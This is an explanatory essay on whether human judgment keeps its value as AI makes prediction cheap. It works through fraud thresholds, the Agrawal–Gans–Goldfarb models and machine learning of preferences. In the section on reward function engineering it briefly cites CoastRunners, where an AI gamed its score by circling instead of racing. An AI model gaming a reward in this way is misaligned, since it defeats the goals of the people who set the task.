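# Whether human judgment keeps its value when AI can also model preferences and trade-offs

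## Prediction, judgment and what it means for them to be complements

In the economics of artificial intelligence, prediction means using known information to estimate something unknown, and judgment means working out how good or bad each possible action would be in each situation. Most decisions need both. Since 2016 economists have argued that AI lowers the cost of prediction and so makes human judgment more valuable. AI systems can now also estimate what people want and recommend trade-offs between their aims, so it is unclear whether the argument still holds, and for whom.

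The argument comes from Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto. In *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), they compared AI with the semiconductor, which made arithmetic cheap. People then began using arithmetic for tasks nobody had thought of as arithmetic, such as photography. The parts of a digital camera gained value because they work together with arithmetic, while film chemicals lost value because arithmetic replaced them. They argue that AI likewise makes prediction cheap, and that judgment gains value because it works together with prediction.

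### The fraud example and the decision threshold

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, use credit card fraud to explain the split between prediction and judgment. A bank must approve or refuse each transaction. It would approve if it knew the customer was genuine and refuse if it knew a thief had the card, but usually it doesn't know which is true. For the prediction, a machine-learning model can estimate the probability of fraud from the amount, the place and the customer's past spending. But to decide what to do about a 10% chance of fraud, the bank also has to know how much it loses by turning away a good customer and by paying a thief. Working out those losses is the judgment, and it takes time and effort.

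The decision-maker picks an action x, the world turns out to be in state θ, and the payoff function u(x, θ) gives the value of that action in that state. The fraud decision has two actions and two states, so it has four payoffs. Prediction supplies the probabilities of the states, and judgment supplies u. Agrawal and colleagues treated u as something a person has to spend time or effort discovering, whereas textbook decision theory takes it as given.

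To see how the two fit together, suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Call the cost of a false alarm (refusing a good customer) F, the cost of a missed case (approving a fraudulent payment) M, and the probability of fraud p. Refusing goes wrong only when the customer is genuine, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Approving goes wrong only when the payment is fraudulent, so its expected cost is p × M. The bank should refuse when

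(1 − p) × F ≤ p × M,

which rearranges to

p ≥ F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version for machine learning, and *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses the form above.

If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed case costs 4, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. At a fraud probability of 30%, refusing has an expected cost of 0.7 and approving 1.2, so the bank refuses. At 10%, refusing has an expected cost of 0.9 and approving 0.4, so it approves. The threshold depends only on the cost of a missed case (M) divided by the cost of a false alarm (F), so costs of $200 and $50 also give 20%. A ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a ratio of 9 gives 10%.

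Elkan's payoffs for card payments show how low the threshold can be. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 because it may prevent further fraud, while refusing a legitimate one loses $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The cost of an error is the difference in payoff between the right action and the wrong one. For a $1,000 payment, a false alarm costs $40 (the $20 loss from annoying the customer plus $20 of lost income) and a missed fraud costs $1,020, so the bank should refuse the payment once the probability of fraud exceeds about 4%. For a $20 payment the threshold is about 34%, though the bank can use the same prediction model for both.

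The same arithmetic gives the cost ratio implied by any threshold. A bank that refuses payments once the probability of fraud reaches 5% acts as if a missed fraud were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms, which aim for the highest share of correct answers, in effect use a 50% threshold and so treat the two errors as equally bad.

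### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if more of one raises the value of an extra unit of the other, and substitutes if it lowers it. Prediction and judgment are therefore complements if better prediction makes an improvement in judgment more valuable. Using both in a decision does not by itself make them complements. If V is the value of a decision, e the quality of prediction and λ the quality of judgment, then the two are complements when the mixed derivative ∂²V/∂e∂λ is positive and substitutes when it is negative.

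The fraud example gives both answers. Suppose ten of 100 payments are fraudulent, and a false alarm costs 1 while a missed fraud costs 4. One bank has worked out these costs and uses the 20% threshold. Another hasn't, so it treats the two errors as equally bad and uses 50%.

| Quality of prediction | Loss at 50% | Loss at 20% | Worth of knowing the costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: every payment has a 10% chance of fraud | 40 | 40 | 0 |
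| Rough: 30 payments at 30%, the other 70 at about 1.4% | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Perfect: the bank knows which ten are fraudulent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no model, both banks approve everything and judgment is worth nothing. With the rough model, the bank that knows its costs refuses the 30 suspicious payments, while the other bank still approves everything. The first bank turns away 21 good customers and misses one fraud, for a loss of 25. From no model to the rough model, prediction and judgment are complements. From the rough model to the perfect one, they are substitutes, because a bank that makes no errors doesn't need to weigh one kind against another.

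The drop to zero occurs because everyone already knows what to do once fraud is identified. A doctor who knows for certain that a liver mass is malignant may still not know whether surgery is worth it for a frail patient of 85. Perfect prediction leaves that judgment to the doctor, but removes the need to think through conditions the patient does not have. The formal 2018 model allows for this kind of ignorance, and it still finds that prediction and judgment are complements in some ranges and substitutes in others. The 2016 essay's unqualified claim that "judgment is a complement to prediction" is therefore too strong, though it may well hold for most of the decisions it was meant to cover.

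### Whose judgment, and who gets paid for it

The 2016 essay concluded that "we'll want more human judgment" and offered this as a reason not to despair about human jobs. That passage combines three claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

That judgment as an activity gains value follows from complementarity alone. It leaves open who or what does the judging.

For *human* judgment to gain value, people must also do it better or more cheaply than machines. The 2018 paper assumes that they do. It restricts judgment to humans in a footnote, and justifies this in the main text on the ground that AI then had no way, beyond rudimentary experiments, to work out a person's utility function. Readers had already raised the problem in the comments on the 2016 essay, which described self-driving cars that predict what a human driver would do. One commenter asked why a machine could not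 likewise predict the human consensus on an ethical question and adopt it. Another answered that predictions about the state of the world complement judgment, while predictions of the right action replace it. The essay partly concedes the point, since it expects people to recast some judgment tasks as a series of predictions.

People who exercise judgment will *earn* more only if they are also scarce. A bank can work out its cost ratio once and apply it to millions of payments, so the ratio may be very valuable but provide work for only a few staff. The supply of workers matters too. A third commenter on the essay expected AI to replace programmers and investment bankers before pre-school teachers, and thought the displaced workers would crowd into jobs that need empathy and push down pay there. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) analyse wages separately in *The Economics of Bicycles for the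 Mind*. In their model, better tools always raise average productivity, but the gap between workers can first narrow and later widen, because tools at first make up for weak skills in carrying out a task and later favour people who are good at spotting what to improve.

The assumption that only people can supply judgment was reasonable in 2018 and is much less so now. Recommender systems estimate what users want from what they click, watch and buy. Developers tune language models on people's ratings of rival answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An assistant built on such a model can pick up a user's budget, worries and appetite for risk from the conversation. Each of these methods produces a preference model, a machine-learned estimate of what a person or group values. It may rest on revealed preferences (what people's choices imply they want) or on stated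 ones (what they say they want). A bank could similarly estimate the cost of a false alarm from records of customers who closed their accounts after a refusal. In Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, a podcast interview, Goldfarb agreed that machines can in principle learn to predict judgment with enough data, but added that there may never be enough data for some kinds of judgment, and that tastes change.

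### Payoffs, opportunities and the right to decide

Part of the disagreement is about what "judgment" means. One meaning is estimating payoffs, which the 2025 paper calls payoff judgment, or knowing which action is best in a given state. The paper adds opportunity judgment, the ability to notice that there is something worth improving or deciding. At the bank, payoff judgment includes estimating the loss from annoying a customer. Opportunity judgment includes noticing that the bank keeps refusing people on their first day abroad and that it could text them a question instead. The threshold formula doesn't help with this because it compares only the actions that somebody has already listed.

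In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, opportunity judgment always complements a cognitive tool such as design software or AI, because the tool makes acting on each opportunity more rewarding. Payoff judgment complements the tool only if people succeed more often when they use it. This condition can fail because workers with a good tool put in less effort, perhaps so much less that their success rate drops.

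People also use "judgment" to mean the right to settle a trade-off, rather than a skill. In a review of Gans's textbook on the microeconomics of AI, Kasy (2026) objects that judgments about payoffs "also involve conflicts of interest and values between different people". Companies typically design social media algorithms to maximise engagement and, through it, advertising revenue. Kasy argues that if this harms democracy or mental health, the fault lies less in the engineers' judgment than in whose objectives the algorithms pursue. Fraud control raises the same problem on a small scale. When a customer's card fails at a petrol station at night, the bank counts the harm to the customer only as some chance of losing their business. The bank, its customers and its regulator may each want a different cost ratio, and better data on the bank's profits will not settle which one to use.

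Having a decision right on paper also guarantees little. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, which is actual control over it. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) applies the distinction to software that acts alone when its confidence is high and passes other cases to a person. Whoever sets the confidence threshold allocates decision rights without changing the organisation chart. If a bank's risk committee approves the default threshold that came with its software, the committee has formal authority but the vendor has real authority. Goldfarb similarly warns companies that choosing an AI vendor means delegating to it their understanding of what matters.

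Separating these meanings resolves some apparent contradictions. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) argues that competent-looking judgment is now abundant because AI can rank job applicants, draft diagnoses and write peer reviews at almost no cost. Legitimacy, the social authority to call a judgment authoritative, has become scarce instead, on this view. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb seem to claim the reverse, but Hill argues that they and Lovén can both be right, because scoring a case against a criterion is different work from deciding which criteria matter or committing an organisation to act, and the costs need not fall together. That distinction is fair, but it leaves open whether machines will also learn to choose the criteria.

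There are four main views on whether human judgment keeps its value when AI can also model preferences, and on what should follow. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb originally argued that cheap prediction makes judgment more valuable, because someone still has to work out what each outcome is worth. Others expect machines to learn judgment too, which would make it cheap as well and leave something else scarce. Lovén suggests this would be legitimacy. More sceptical writers hold that machines learn what people choose, which is not always what people value. Finally, some argue that people should set the trade-offs even if machines can guess them. Kasy argues this because people have conflicting interests in what the objectives should be, and Gans because a model trained only to predict stays useful when priorities change.

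## The view that cheap prediction makes judgment more valuable

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have argued, in essays for managers and in formal models, that cheap prediction makes judgment more valuable. In the essays they expect demand for human judgment to rise in general, but in the models the effect depends on how hard the judgment is and what people use it to find out, and some kinds of judgment lose value.

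### The essays of 2016 and 2017

The 2016 essay splits every human activity into data, prediction, judgment, action and outcomes. Its example is a patient who sees a doctor about a pain. X-rays and blood tests supply the data, and the diagnosis is a prediction of what each treatment would lead to. The doctor and patient then use judgment to weigh the options, considering the patient's age, lifestyle and family. If AI makes diagnosis cheap, people will seek it more often and doctors will catch more conditions early enough to treat. Each condition requires a decision about treatment, so demand for judgment rises.

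This argument depends on cheaper predictions leading to more decisions. One reader commented under the essay that better prediction should also mean fewer emergencies, late interventions and hopeless cases, where many painful ethical choices arise. Both effects are plausible, and the essay has no numbers to show which is larger.

A year later, in *AI leads to reward function engineering* (2017), the three economists gave the name "reward function engineering" to the job of deciding how much each action is worth, given what the AI predicts. A card network, for example, has to weigh missed fraud against annoyed customers, and may want a different trade-off for wealthy cardholders than for occasional users. "No AI can make that call," they wrote. They considered the objection that an AI could find the most profitable trade-off from customer data, but answered that someone would still have to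 tell it how to measure profit.

They support this with CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI learned to maximise its score by going round in circles instead of finishing the course. They argue that organisations face the same problem, because the goal an organisation can give a machine usually differs from its true goal, which is hard to measure. The example is a good reason to have someone check the reward an AI is given, but it is weaker evidence that people are good at setting rewards, because people chose the score as the reward in CoastRunners.

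Sometimes people can set the rewards in advance, as with self-driving cars, which must act the moment they have a prediction. In other cases there are too many possible predictions to think through beforehand, so a person waits for the prediction and then works out the rewards. The essay expressed "little doubt" that demand for this work would flourish, but said it was too early to tell whether people would have more or less decision-making work overall. The abridged version in The Irish Times, *Rise of AI will raise importance of good human judgment*, says only that demand "might" flourish.

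### The 2018 model: one decision, two states

Agrawal and colleagues set out the formal argument in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018). Their model has two states of the world and two actions. The safe action pays S in either state. The risky action pays either R, which is better than S, or r, which is worse. The decision-maker doesn't know in advance which it pays in each state, and gives R a probability of v. Prediction reveals the state, while judgment reveals whether the risky action pays R or r in a particular state.

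Suppose the frail 85-year-old patient's liver mass is equally likely to be malignant or benign, and that waiting is worth 6 in either case. Surgery is worth 10 if it is right for this patient and 0 if it is wrong. Before thinking it over, the doctor gives surgery a 50% chance of being right if the mass is malignant and, separately, a 50% chance if it is benign, since a benign mass may still be painful enough to remove. So R = 10, S = 6, r = 0 and v = 0.5. Operating without further thought is worth 5 on average, so the doctor's default is to wait.

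Prediction alone is worth nothing in this example. A doctor who learns that the mass is malignant, but has not worked out whether surgery suits the patient, still expects a payoff of 5 from operating and 6 from waiting, and so would wait.

Judgment takes time. In each period spent thinking about one state, the decision-maker has a probability λ of working out the payoff. Each period of delay multiplies the eventual payoff by a discount factor δ, which is below 1. Adding up over all the periods that the thinking might take gives

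λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ),

which is the share of the payoff left after the expected delay. Agrawal and colleagues use it as their measure of the quality of judgment. If each period of delay costs a tenth of the payoff, a doctor with a 60% chance of reaching an answer per period has a λ̂ of about 0.94. One with a 23% chance has a λ̂ of about 0.75.

With a perfect prediction, the doctor needs to think only about the state that has occurred. Half the time surgery is right and yields 10, and half the time the doctor waits and gets 6, for an average of 8. Allowing for the delay, prediction and judgment together are worth 8λ̂, which is more than the 6 from simply waiting only if λ̂ is above 0.75.

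Without a prediction, the doctor has two strategies worth considering besides waiting:

- Think about one state, and operate if surgery is right for it. Surgery then pays 10 if that state has occurred and an expected 5 if the other has, or 7.5 on average. Half the time surgery is wrong for the first state and the doctor waits, so the strategy is worth 6.75λ̂.
- Think about one state and, if surgery is right for it, think about the other too. The doctor operates only if surgery is right for both. This is worth 4λ̂² + 3λ̂, where the square reflects the second round of delay.

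Agrawal and colleagues prove that no other way of thinking through the decision is ever best. If surgery is wrong for the first state, nothing the doctor could learn about the second would justify operating, so the doctor has no reason to think further.

| Quality of judgment (λ̂) | Best value without prediction | Value with perfect prediction | Gain from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.000 (wait) | 6.000 (wait) | 0 |
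| 0.80 | 6.000 (wait) | 6.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.90 | 6.075 (think about one state) | 7.200 | 1.125 |
| 0.94 | 6.354 (go on to the second if needed) | 7.520 | 1.166 |
| 1.00 | 7.000 (go on to the second if needed) | 8.000 | 1.000 |

Once judgment is good enough to be worth using, the gain from prediction rises as judgment improves until λ̂ reaches 0.9375, and then falls. Prediction and judgment are therefore complements below that point and substitutes above it. This matches the paper's second proposition, which puts the turning point where it becomes worthwhile to think about both states. With these numbers, the turning point is 7.5 (the average payoff from operating after checking one state) divided by 8 (the average payoff from knowing the right action).

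A slow thinker doesn't have time to work through both states, so they need the prediction to know which one to work through. If they could think much faster, they could work through both and would often find that the same action is right in each, in which case the prediction would no longer matter.

In their abstract, Agrawal and colleagues say prediction and judgment are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". This condition covers the top row of the table, where judgment is too slow to be worth using and prediction adds nothing, but it leaves out the fall at the bottom, where judgment is very easy.

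The fall probably matters little in practice, because prediction is still worth 1.0 to a perfect judge, far more than to a poor one. The range in which prediction and judgment are substitutes also disappears if one of the states has a probability of 60% instead of 50%, since the turning point then moves up to 1. Over the whole span, they clearly complement each other. Prediction alone adds nothing to the default of 6, perfect judgment alone adds 1, and both together add 2. The model therefore supports the 2016 claim fairly well for a single decision that needs real thought.

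The model also assumes, less realistically, that the decision-maker forgets the payoffs as soon as the decision is over. That roughly fits a doctor, who has to find out what each patient wants, but not a bank, which can keep its cost ratio on file. Agrawal and colleagues report that most of their results hold when experience lasts, but lasting judgment also makes automation possible.

### Which decisions are left for people

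On this account, self-driving cars became possible because people can fairly easily describe what a car should do once the situation is identified. People still supply this judgment, but they do so once and write it into the software. To see how much that leaves for people to do, Agrawal and colleagues extend the model to N states, ranked from most common to rarest.

The first k states come up so often that people already know the right action and have programmed a machine to take it. The AI can also recognise the states from k + 1 to m, but nobody has worked out in advance what to do in them, so a person judges each one when it arises. The AI cannot tell the remaining states apart, so the best choice there is the safe default. If all N states are equally likely, the value of the whole arrangement is

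V = [k × A + (m − k) × λ̂A + (N − m) × S] / N,

where A = vR + (1 − v)S is the average payoff from knowing the right action. In the surgery example A is 8. The machine gets all of it in the first k states, because it doesn't have to stop and think, while people get only λ̂ of it.

A machine can apply a default as well as a person can, so people are left with the m − k states that are neither routine nor very rare. Many economists, including Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, have assumed that people keep their advantage in the most complex tasks. Agrawal and colleagues doubt this, because judgment is of little use where nobody knows the best action. They present the argument as speculation, and it depends on there being a safe default, which a car that meets something unrecognisable on a motorway may not have.

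Suppose there are 100 equally likely states, with the payoffs of the surgery example and human judgment of quality 0.9.

| Stage | Programmed in advance (k) | Recognised by the AI (m) | Left to human judgment (m − k) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 60 | 20 | 7.04 |
| The AI recognises more states | 40 | 80 | 40 | 7.28 |
| People program more of the answers | 70 | 80 | 10 | 7.52 |

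Better prediction first doubles the number of states that need a human judge, m − k. Once people have programmed more of the answers, that number falls to half its original level, even though the total value keeps rising. The benefit of a small improvement in human judgment is proportional to m − k, so it also doubles and then falls by three quarters. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the first change may cause the second, since more occasions for human judgment give people more opportunities to study it and turn it into code.

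So cheap prediction makes human judgment more valuable only while m grows faster than k, and the model doesn't determine which grows faster. This seems a more serious limit on the argument than the range in the two-state model where prediction and judgment are substitutes, because it applies even if people remain the only source of judgment.

### Hidden costs and hidden opportunities

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, ask which kinds of judgment gain from better prediction. The risky action now yields R in a good state and r in a bad one, and the decision-maker knows these payoffs and that the two states are equally likely. Judgment here means noticing a hidden opportunity, which adds Δ to the payoff in the good state, or a hidden cost, which subtracts Δ from it. The opportunity and the cost are equally likely and never occur together.

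Suppose a company is deciding whether to expand abroad. Staying at home pays 6. Expanding pays 10 if foreign demand is good and 0 if it is bad. There is a 25% chance that a local partner is available, which would raise the payoff under good demand from 10 to 16, and a 25% chance of a legal problem, which would cut it from 10 to 4. The company learns about either only if someone there notices it.

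Without a forecast of demand, expansion is worth 5, so the company stays at home. Noticing the legal problem doesn't change that decision, but if the company notices the partner, expansion is worth 8, which is 2 more than staying at home. The probability of this gain is 25%, so the ability to spot the opportunity is worth 0.5.

With a perfect forecast, the company expands whenever demand is good, with or without the partner, so spotting the partner no longer affects the decision. Spotting the legal problem now changes the decision, because the company stays at home and gets 6 instead of 4. Demand is good and the problem is present one time in eight, so being able to spot the problem is worth 0.25 on average.

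Better prediction has therefore reduced the value of spotting opportunities from 0.5 to zero and raised the value of spotting costs from zero to 0.25. Judgment has value only if it might change the decision, and prediction changes what a company would do by default. A cautious company that gets a good forecast is already inclined to act when demand looks good, so it now needs someone who can see a reason to hold back rather than a reason to act.

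In this example, the value of someone who is equally good at spotting both falls from 0.5 to 0.25. In general, prediction complements such all-round judgment only if S − r is more than twice R − S, meaning that the possible loss from acting is more than twice the possible gain. Here the loss is 6 and the gain is 4. If staying at home is worth 7 instead of 6, the condition holds, and the value of all-round judgment rises from 0.25 to 0.375. A modest change in the payoffs therefore reverses the result, which fits poorly with the 2017 essay's claim that people with good judgment "will become more valuable, not less".

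The result also depends on the company being cautious by default. Suppose that staying at home pays only 4, so that the company would expand even without a forecast, and that a hidden attribute is worth 8. The ability to spot costs is then worth 0.75 without the forecast and 0.25 with it, because the forecast already keeps the company out of bad markets. A safer generalisation is that prediction shifts the value of judgment towards whichever kind could still change the decision, and that kind will vary from one business to another.

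The two 2018 papers also differ on what sort of AI suits someone with good judgment. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, by Agrawal and colleagues, concludes that better judgment makes accurate predictions more valuable relative to frequent ones. In the paper on hidden costs, a designer can get more frequent predictions only by accepting less reliable ones. Better judgment about hidden costs then favours frequency, because a person who spots a problem can fall back on the safe action. The set-ups differ, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but a manager choosing a system could cite either paper.

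### Bicycles for the mind

In their 2025 paper, Agrawal and colleagues move from a single decision to work that a person improves in rounds, such as designing a product or writing a report. In each round, the worker notices something to improve with probability γ, which measures opportunity judgment. If the worker notices nothing, the work ends. Otherwise, the worker puts in effort, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. The worker gets the value of a success, Δ, with probability α, which measures payoff judgment.

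Call the net benefit of each round M, and leave out discounting. The value of the whole process is then

V = γM / (1 − γ).

A worker with a γ of 0.5 completes one round on average, and a worker with a γ of 0.9 completes nine. A tool that adds 1 to the benefit of each round therefore adds an average of 1 to the first worker's total benefit and 9 to the second's. This is why opportunity judgment always complements the tool.

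For payoff judgment, the relevant part is M = pαΔ − c, where p is the probability of success, αΔ is the value of each success, and c is the cost of effort. A higher α makes each success worth more but doesn't change the value of saving effort, so it makes the tool more valuable only if the tool raises p.

Agrawal and colleagues first work through a case in which the value of judgment rises. A physician uses an AI to help with diagnosis, and each extra unit of the physician's own effort is harder than the last. The physician puts in less effort, but diagnoses still become more accurate. The tool is most valuable to physicians who can find a treatment for what they diagnose, and has little value for those who can't. Agrawal and colleagues suggest giving such tools first to physicians with the knowledge and authority to act on a diagnosis, and perhaps widening the right to prescribe.

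Later in the paper they use a version in which every unit of effort costs the same and the probability of success is √(se + θ), where s is the worker's skill, e is effort and θ is the quality of the tool. The best choice of effort then gives

M = α²Δ²s/4 + θ/s.

The tool's contribution is θ/s, which does not depend on α, the share of the time a worker knows what to do with a success. For example, suppose Δ is 1.6, s is 1 and θ is 0.1. With the tool, a worker who always knows what to do (α = 1) cuts effort from 0.64 to 0.54 and still succeeds 80% of the time. A worker who knows only half the time (α = 0.5) cuts effort from 0.16 to 0.06 and still succeeds 40% of the time. Both workers gain 0.1 because the tool saves each of them that much effort.

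This matters for the original argument because the 2018 model was about payoff judgment. In 2025 the same economists find that a gain is guaranteed only for opportunity judgment. They still expect payoff judgment to benefit in general, and the result that success rates stay constant comes from one formula chosen for convenience. Researchers would need to measure in each occupation whether people reduce their effort enough to cancel the gain.

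Agrawal and colleagues found little research that measures these abilities separately. The closest study they cite is an experiment by Roldán-Monés (2024), who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved in areas such as credibility and refutation. The 2025 paper treats clarity as a matter of execution and the rest as judgment. That reading is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it.

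The paper also gives an argument against full automation. An automated system has to work with judgment that people specified in advance, so Agrawal and colleagues set its γ and α at a fraction of the human levels. Small shortfalls add up over many rounds. If the human γ is 0.9 and the machine reaches 90% of that, its γ is 0.81 and it completes about 4.3 rounds on average instead of the human's nine. Agrawal and colleagues also describe a paradox in which better tools make automation less attractive, because they raise the value of what people do with them.

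Both steps depend heavily on assumptions. The fractions cannot exceed one, so the machine's judgment can never be better than the person's. The improvement in tools also helps only the person. If progress in AI improves both the person's tools and the automated system, the paradox need not arise.

### Prat and the admissions office

Andrea Prat, an economist at Columbia University, responded to the 2018 model in the volume that published it. In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019), Prat mainly praises the model for dropping the usual assumption that decision-makers know their payoff function, which Prat considers highly unrealistic. Few banks, for example, know how much they lose in the long run by treating a good customer as a suspected fraudster.

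Prat's example is university admissions. An algorithm trained on past students can predict an applicant's grades fairly well, although the university has grades only for those who enrolled. But the university doesn't know how much good grades contribute to its long-term goal of producing inspiring, successful and ethical graduates who will sustain its reputation and finances. Prat concludes that better prediction should push university leaders to ask harder questions about their goals, and that analysing big data will not answer those questions.

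Prat's case for judgment is strongest on one of the example's two problems, how much a university should value an ethical graduate against a rich one. The answer depends on what the university is for, which records of past graduates cannot settle. The other problem, how grades relate to later careers and donations, is a factual question, and a university could collect the data over time.

Prat adds that applicants respond to the way a university selects them, with help from an industry of consultants, and fraudsters respond to the way banks screen payments. A new algorithm therefore changes the behaviour it was trained to predict. There are no data yet on how people will behave under a system nobody has used, so the organisation has to reason about how they will react.

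Cheaper AI also affects how organisations reward their staff. A university could tell its admissions office to admit students who will get high grades, which is easy to check but only loosely related to the real goal. Or it could ask the office to build the university's reputation, which is closer to the goal but hard to assess. Prat thinks cheaper AI strengthens the case for rewarding judgment. Agrawal and colleagues reach a similar view from contract theory. They expect employers to rely more on subjective assessments of performance, because nobody can specify in advance what a worker should do when a task needs judgment. People may then find it harder to prove that their judgment is good, even as good judgment becomes more valuable.

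### The assumption that only people can judge

These arguments all concern the value of judgment. Agrawal and colleagues need their footnote's assumption that only humans can exercise judgment to reach a conclusion about people. Their proofs don't use this assumption. In the two-state model, λ̂ measures how quickly the judge reaches an answer, and the mathematics is the same whether the judge is a doctor or a computer.

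Suppose a machine could judge the surgery decision with a λ̂ of 0.95, compared with the doctor's 0.9. The machine's judgment would be worth 1.6 more than the default of waiting with a perfect prediction, and about 0.46 more without one. The prediction would still make judgment much more valuable, but the machine would yield 7.6 and the doctor 7.2, so the doctor's judgment would add nothing to the machine's.

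Machines in the model already apply judgment in the k states that people have programmed, so the assumption rules out only a machine that works out payoffs for itself. The assumption has also persisted in later work. Kasy (2026), in *Review Microeconomics of AI*, notes that Gans's new textbook still focuses throughout on human decision-makers and treats AI as a source of information about the state of the world.

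Agrawal and colleagues based this view on AI's inability, in 2018, to work out a person's utility function, and did not present it as permanent. In their paper on hidden costs, from the same year, they called judgment uniquely human "at the moment" and conjectured that a machine could learn it from the occasions when people step in.

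## The view that machines will learn judgment too

Agrawal and colleagues ended their 2018 paper on hidden costs with the conjecture that machines may be able to learn judgment from what people do, even though people often can't explain how they judge. They defined judgment as an intervention that nobody can describe in advance, because people could program anything they could describe. But a machine-learning model needs examples rather than descriptions. When a manager calls off an expansion abroad because of a legal problem, the company's software can store the circumstances and the decision. After enough such cases, prediction replaces judgment because the software can predict when the manager would step in, and it stops recommending expansion in those circumstances.

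On this view, judgment is one more thing to predict. Estimating the unknown payoff function u(x, θ) from people's known past decisions fits the definition of prediction. Machines' estimates only have to become good enough that consulting a person is no longer worthwhile, and this doesn't require machines to have values of their own.

### Collecting examples of judgment

A company can design its software to collect these examples. Agrawal and colleagues suggest making predictions more often, because each one encourages people to consider the alternatives and so reveal what they think of them.

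Sometimes the software should do the opposite and withhold its forecast. A company with a perfect forecast of foreign demand will have records of managers who stopped an expansion over a legal problem, but none of managers who started one because of a local partner. The software can collect examples of the second kind only when it withholds the forecast. With the payoffs from the earlier expansion example, each withheld forecast lowers the company's payoff by 1.75 on average. That loss may be worthwhile if the lesson applies to thousands of later decisions.

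The same paper finds that people with limited attention should watch only situations where a hidden cost or opportunity is large. If they do, the examples will come mainly from decisions where human judgment is worth most.

Ordinary work can supply examples too. Every's *Can AI Learn Good Judgment?* (2026) describes the online publication's attempt to train an AI copy editor on 30,027 past edits, using the suggestions of one editor, Kate Lee. Good editing is hard to reduce to rules, but it leaves a long record. We can't tell from the size of that record how closely the AI will match the editor.

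### How machines estimate preferences

Most methods for learning preferences start from a model of choice. People don't always pick the option they value more, so the model treats the better option as more likely rather than certain. In its most common form, the probability that a person prefers a to b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))).

If the two options are equally good, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if u(a) is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2.

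The same formula turns choices into estimates of value. Suppose 73% of patients choose tablets over injections, and 73% choose injections over surgery. Each gap in value is then 1, so tablets are 2 above surgery, and the model predicts, without data on that choice, that 88% of patients would choose tablets over surgery. The estimates don't show whether patients like all three treatments or dislike them all, because the formula uses only the differences in value.

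A reward model applies this method to options too numerous to compare one by one. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A neural network scores each answer, and training adjusts the network until its scores make people's choices as probable as possible under the formula. Developers then train a language model to write answers that get high scores. The reward model serves as the payoff function, and it can score answers that nobody has rated. This partly answers the 2017 essay's claim that reward function engineering needs a person. People still supply the comparisons and decide what the raters should look for, but nobody has to write down what makes an answer good.

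Inverse reinforcement learning uses behaviour instead of ratings. It looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that earns the most of a given reward. For example, a driver who slows down before blind corners is giving up time for safety, and the driver's speed is evidence of how much time that safety is worth to them. Behaviour alone can't determine the reward, since a reward of zero for everything would make any way of driving equally good. The method therefore needs an extra assumption, such as the choice model above.

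A simple case needs only one number. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose risk of a disease is above 20% and leaves the others alone. Rearranging the formula for the decision threshold gives the doctor's cost ratio:

M / F = (1 − p) / p = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

A doctor who treats patients only when their risk of disease is at least 20% acts as if missing a sick patient were four times as bad as treating a healthy one. Records usually give a range instead of an exact threshold. If the doctor treated everyone with a risk of 22% or more and nobody with a risk of 18% or less, the ratio is between about 3.5 and 4.6. The inference also assumes that the doctor estimates risk correctly. A doctor who mistakes a 20% risk for a 50% one would treat the same patients while considering the two errors equally bad.

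A system can also ask the doctor questions. It might start by asking whether the doctor would treat at a risk of 50%, and then at 25% if the answer is yes. Each answer halves the range, so seven consistent answers locate the threshold to within one percentage point. Real answers are less consistent, so the system would need more of them. Questions can cover situations that haven't happened yet, but the answers are stated preferences and may differ from what the doctor would do.

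### Rare events, privacy and unwilling trainers

Agrawal and colleagues gave several reasons why machines might not learn judgment. One is that some events, such as presidential elections held every four years, happen too rarely to provide enough examples.

Pooling records from many firms makes this limit much looser. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 decisions a year, and a machine needs 300 examples of how people handle a situation before it can copy them. Collecting those examples takes three years if the situation arises in 1% of decisions, and 300 years if it arises once in 10,000. A software vendor that learns from 1,000 such firms would collect 300 examples of the rarer situation in about four months, provided that the firms want similar things.

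Language models loosen it further, because they have already learned from general text, which contains many accounts of people weighing pain against a longer life, or money against time. A language model could use these to estimate how much patients with a new disease would mind losing their sight, without any records of that disease. The election example is about predicting a rare state of the world. What people care about usually changes much less than the situations they face, so rarity is probably a bigger obstacle to predicting outcomes than to estimating payoffs. Rarity also makes judgment harder for humans, who have seen few cases themselves.

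A lack of feedback may be harder to overcome. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) considers whether a model could generate its own practice instead of learning from experts. It concludes that this works where results are easy to check, but fails for judgment tasks with slow and ambiguous feedback. A company may not know for years whether it hired the right chief executive, and even then it won't know how the other candidates would have done. People learn slowly from such decisions too, but a machine can't overcome the lack of feedback by practising faster.

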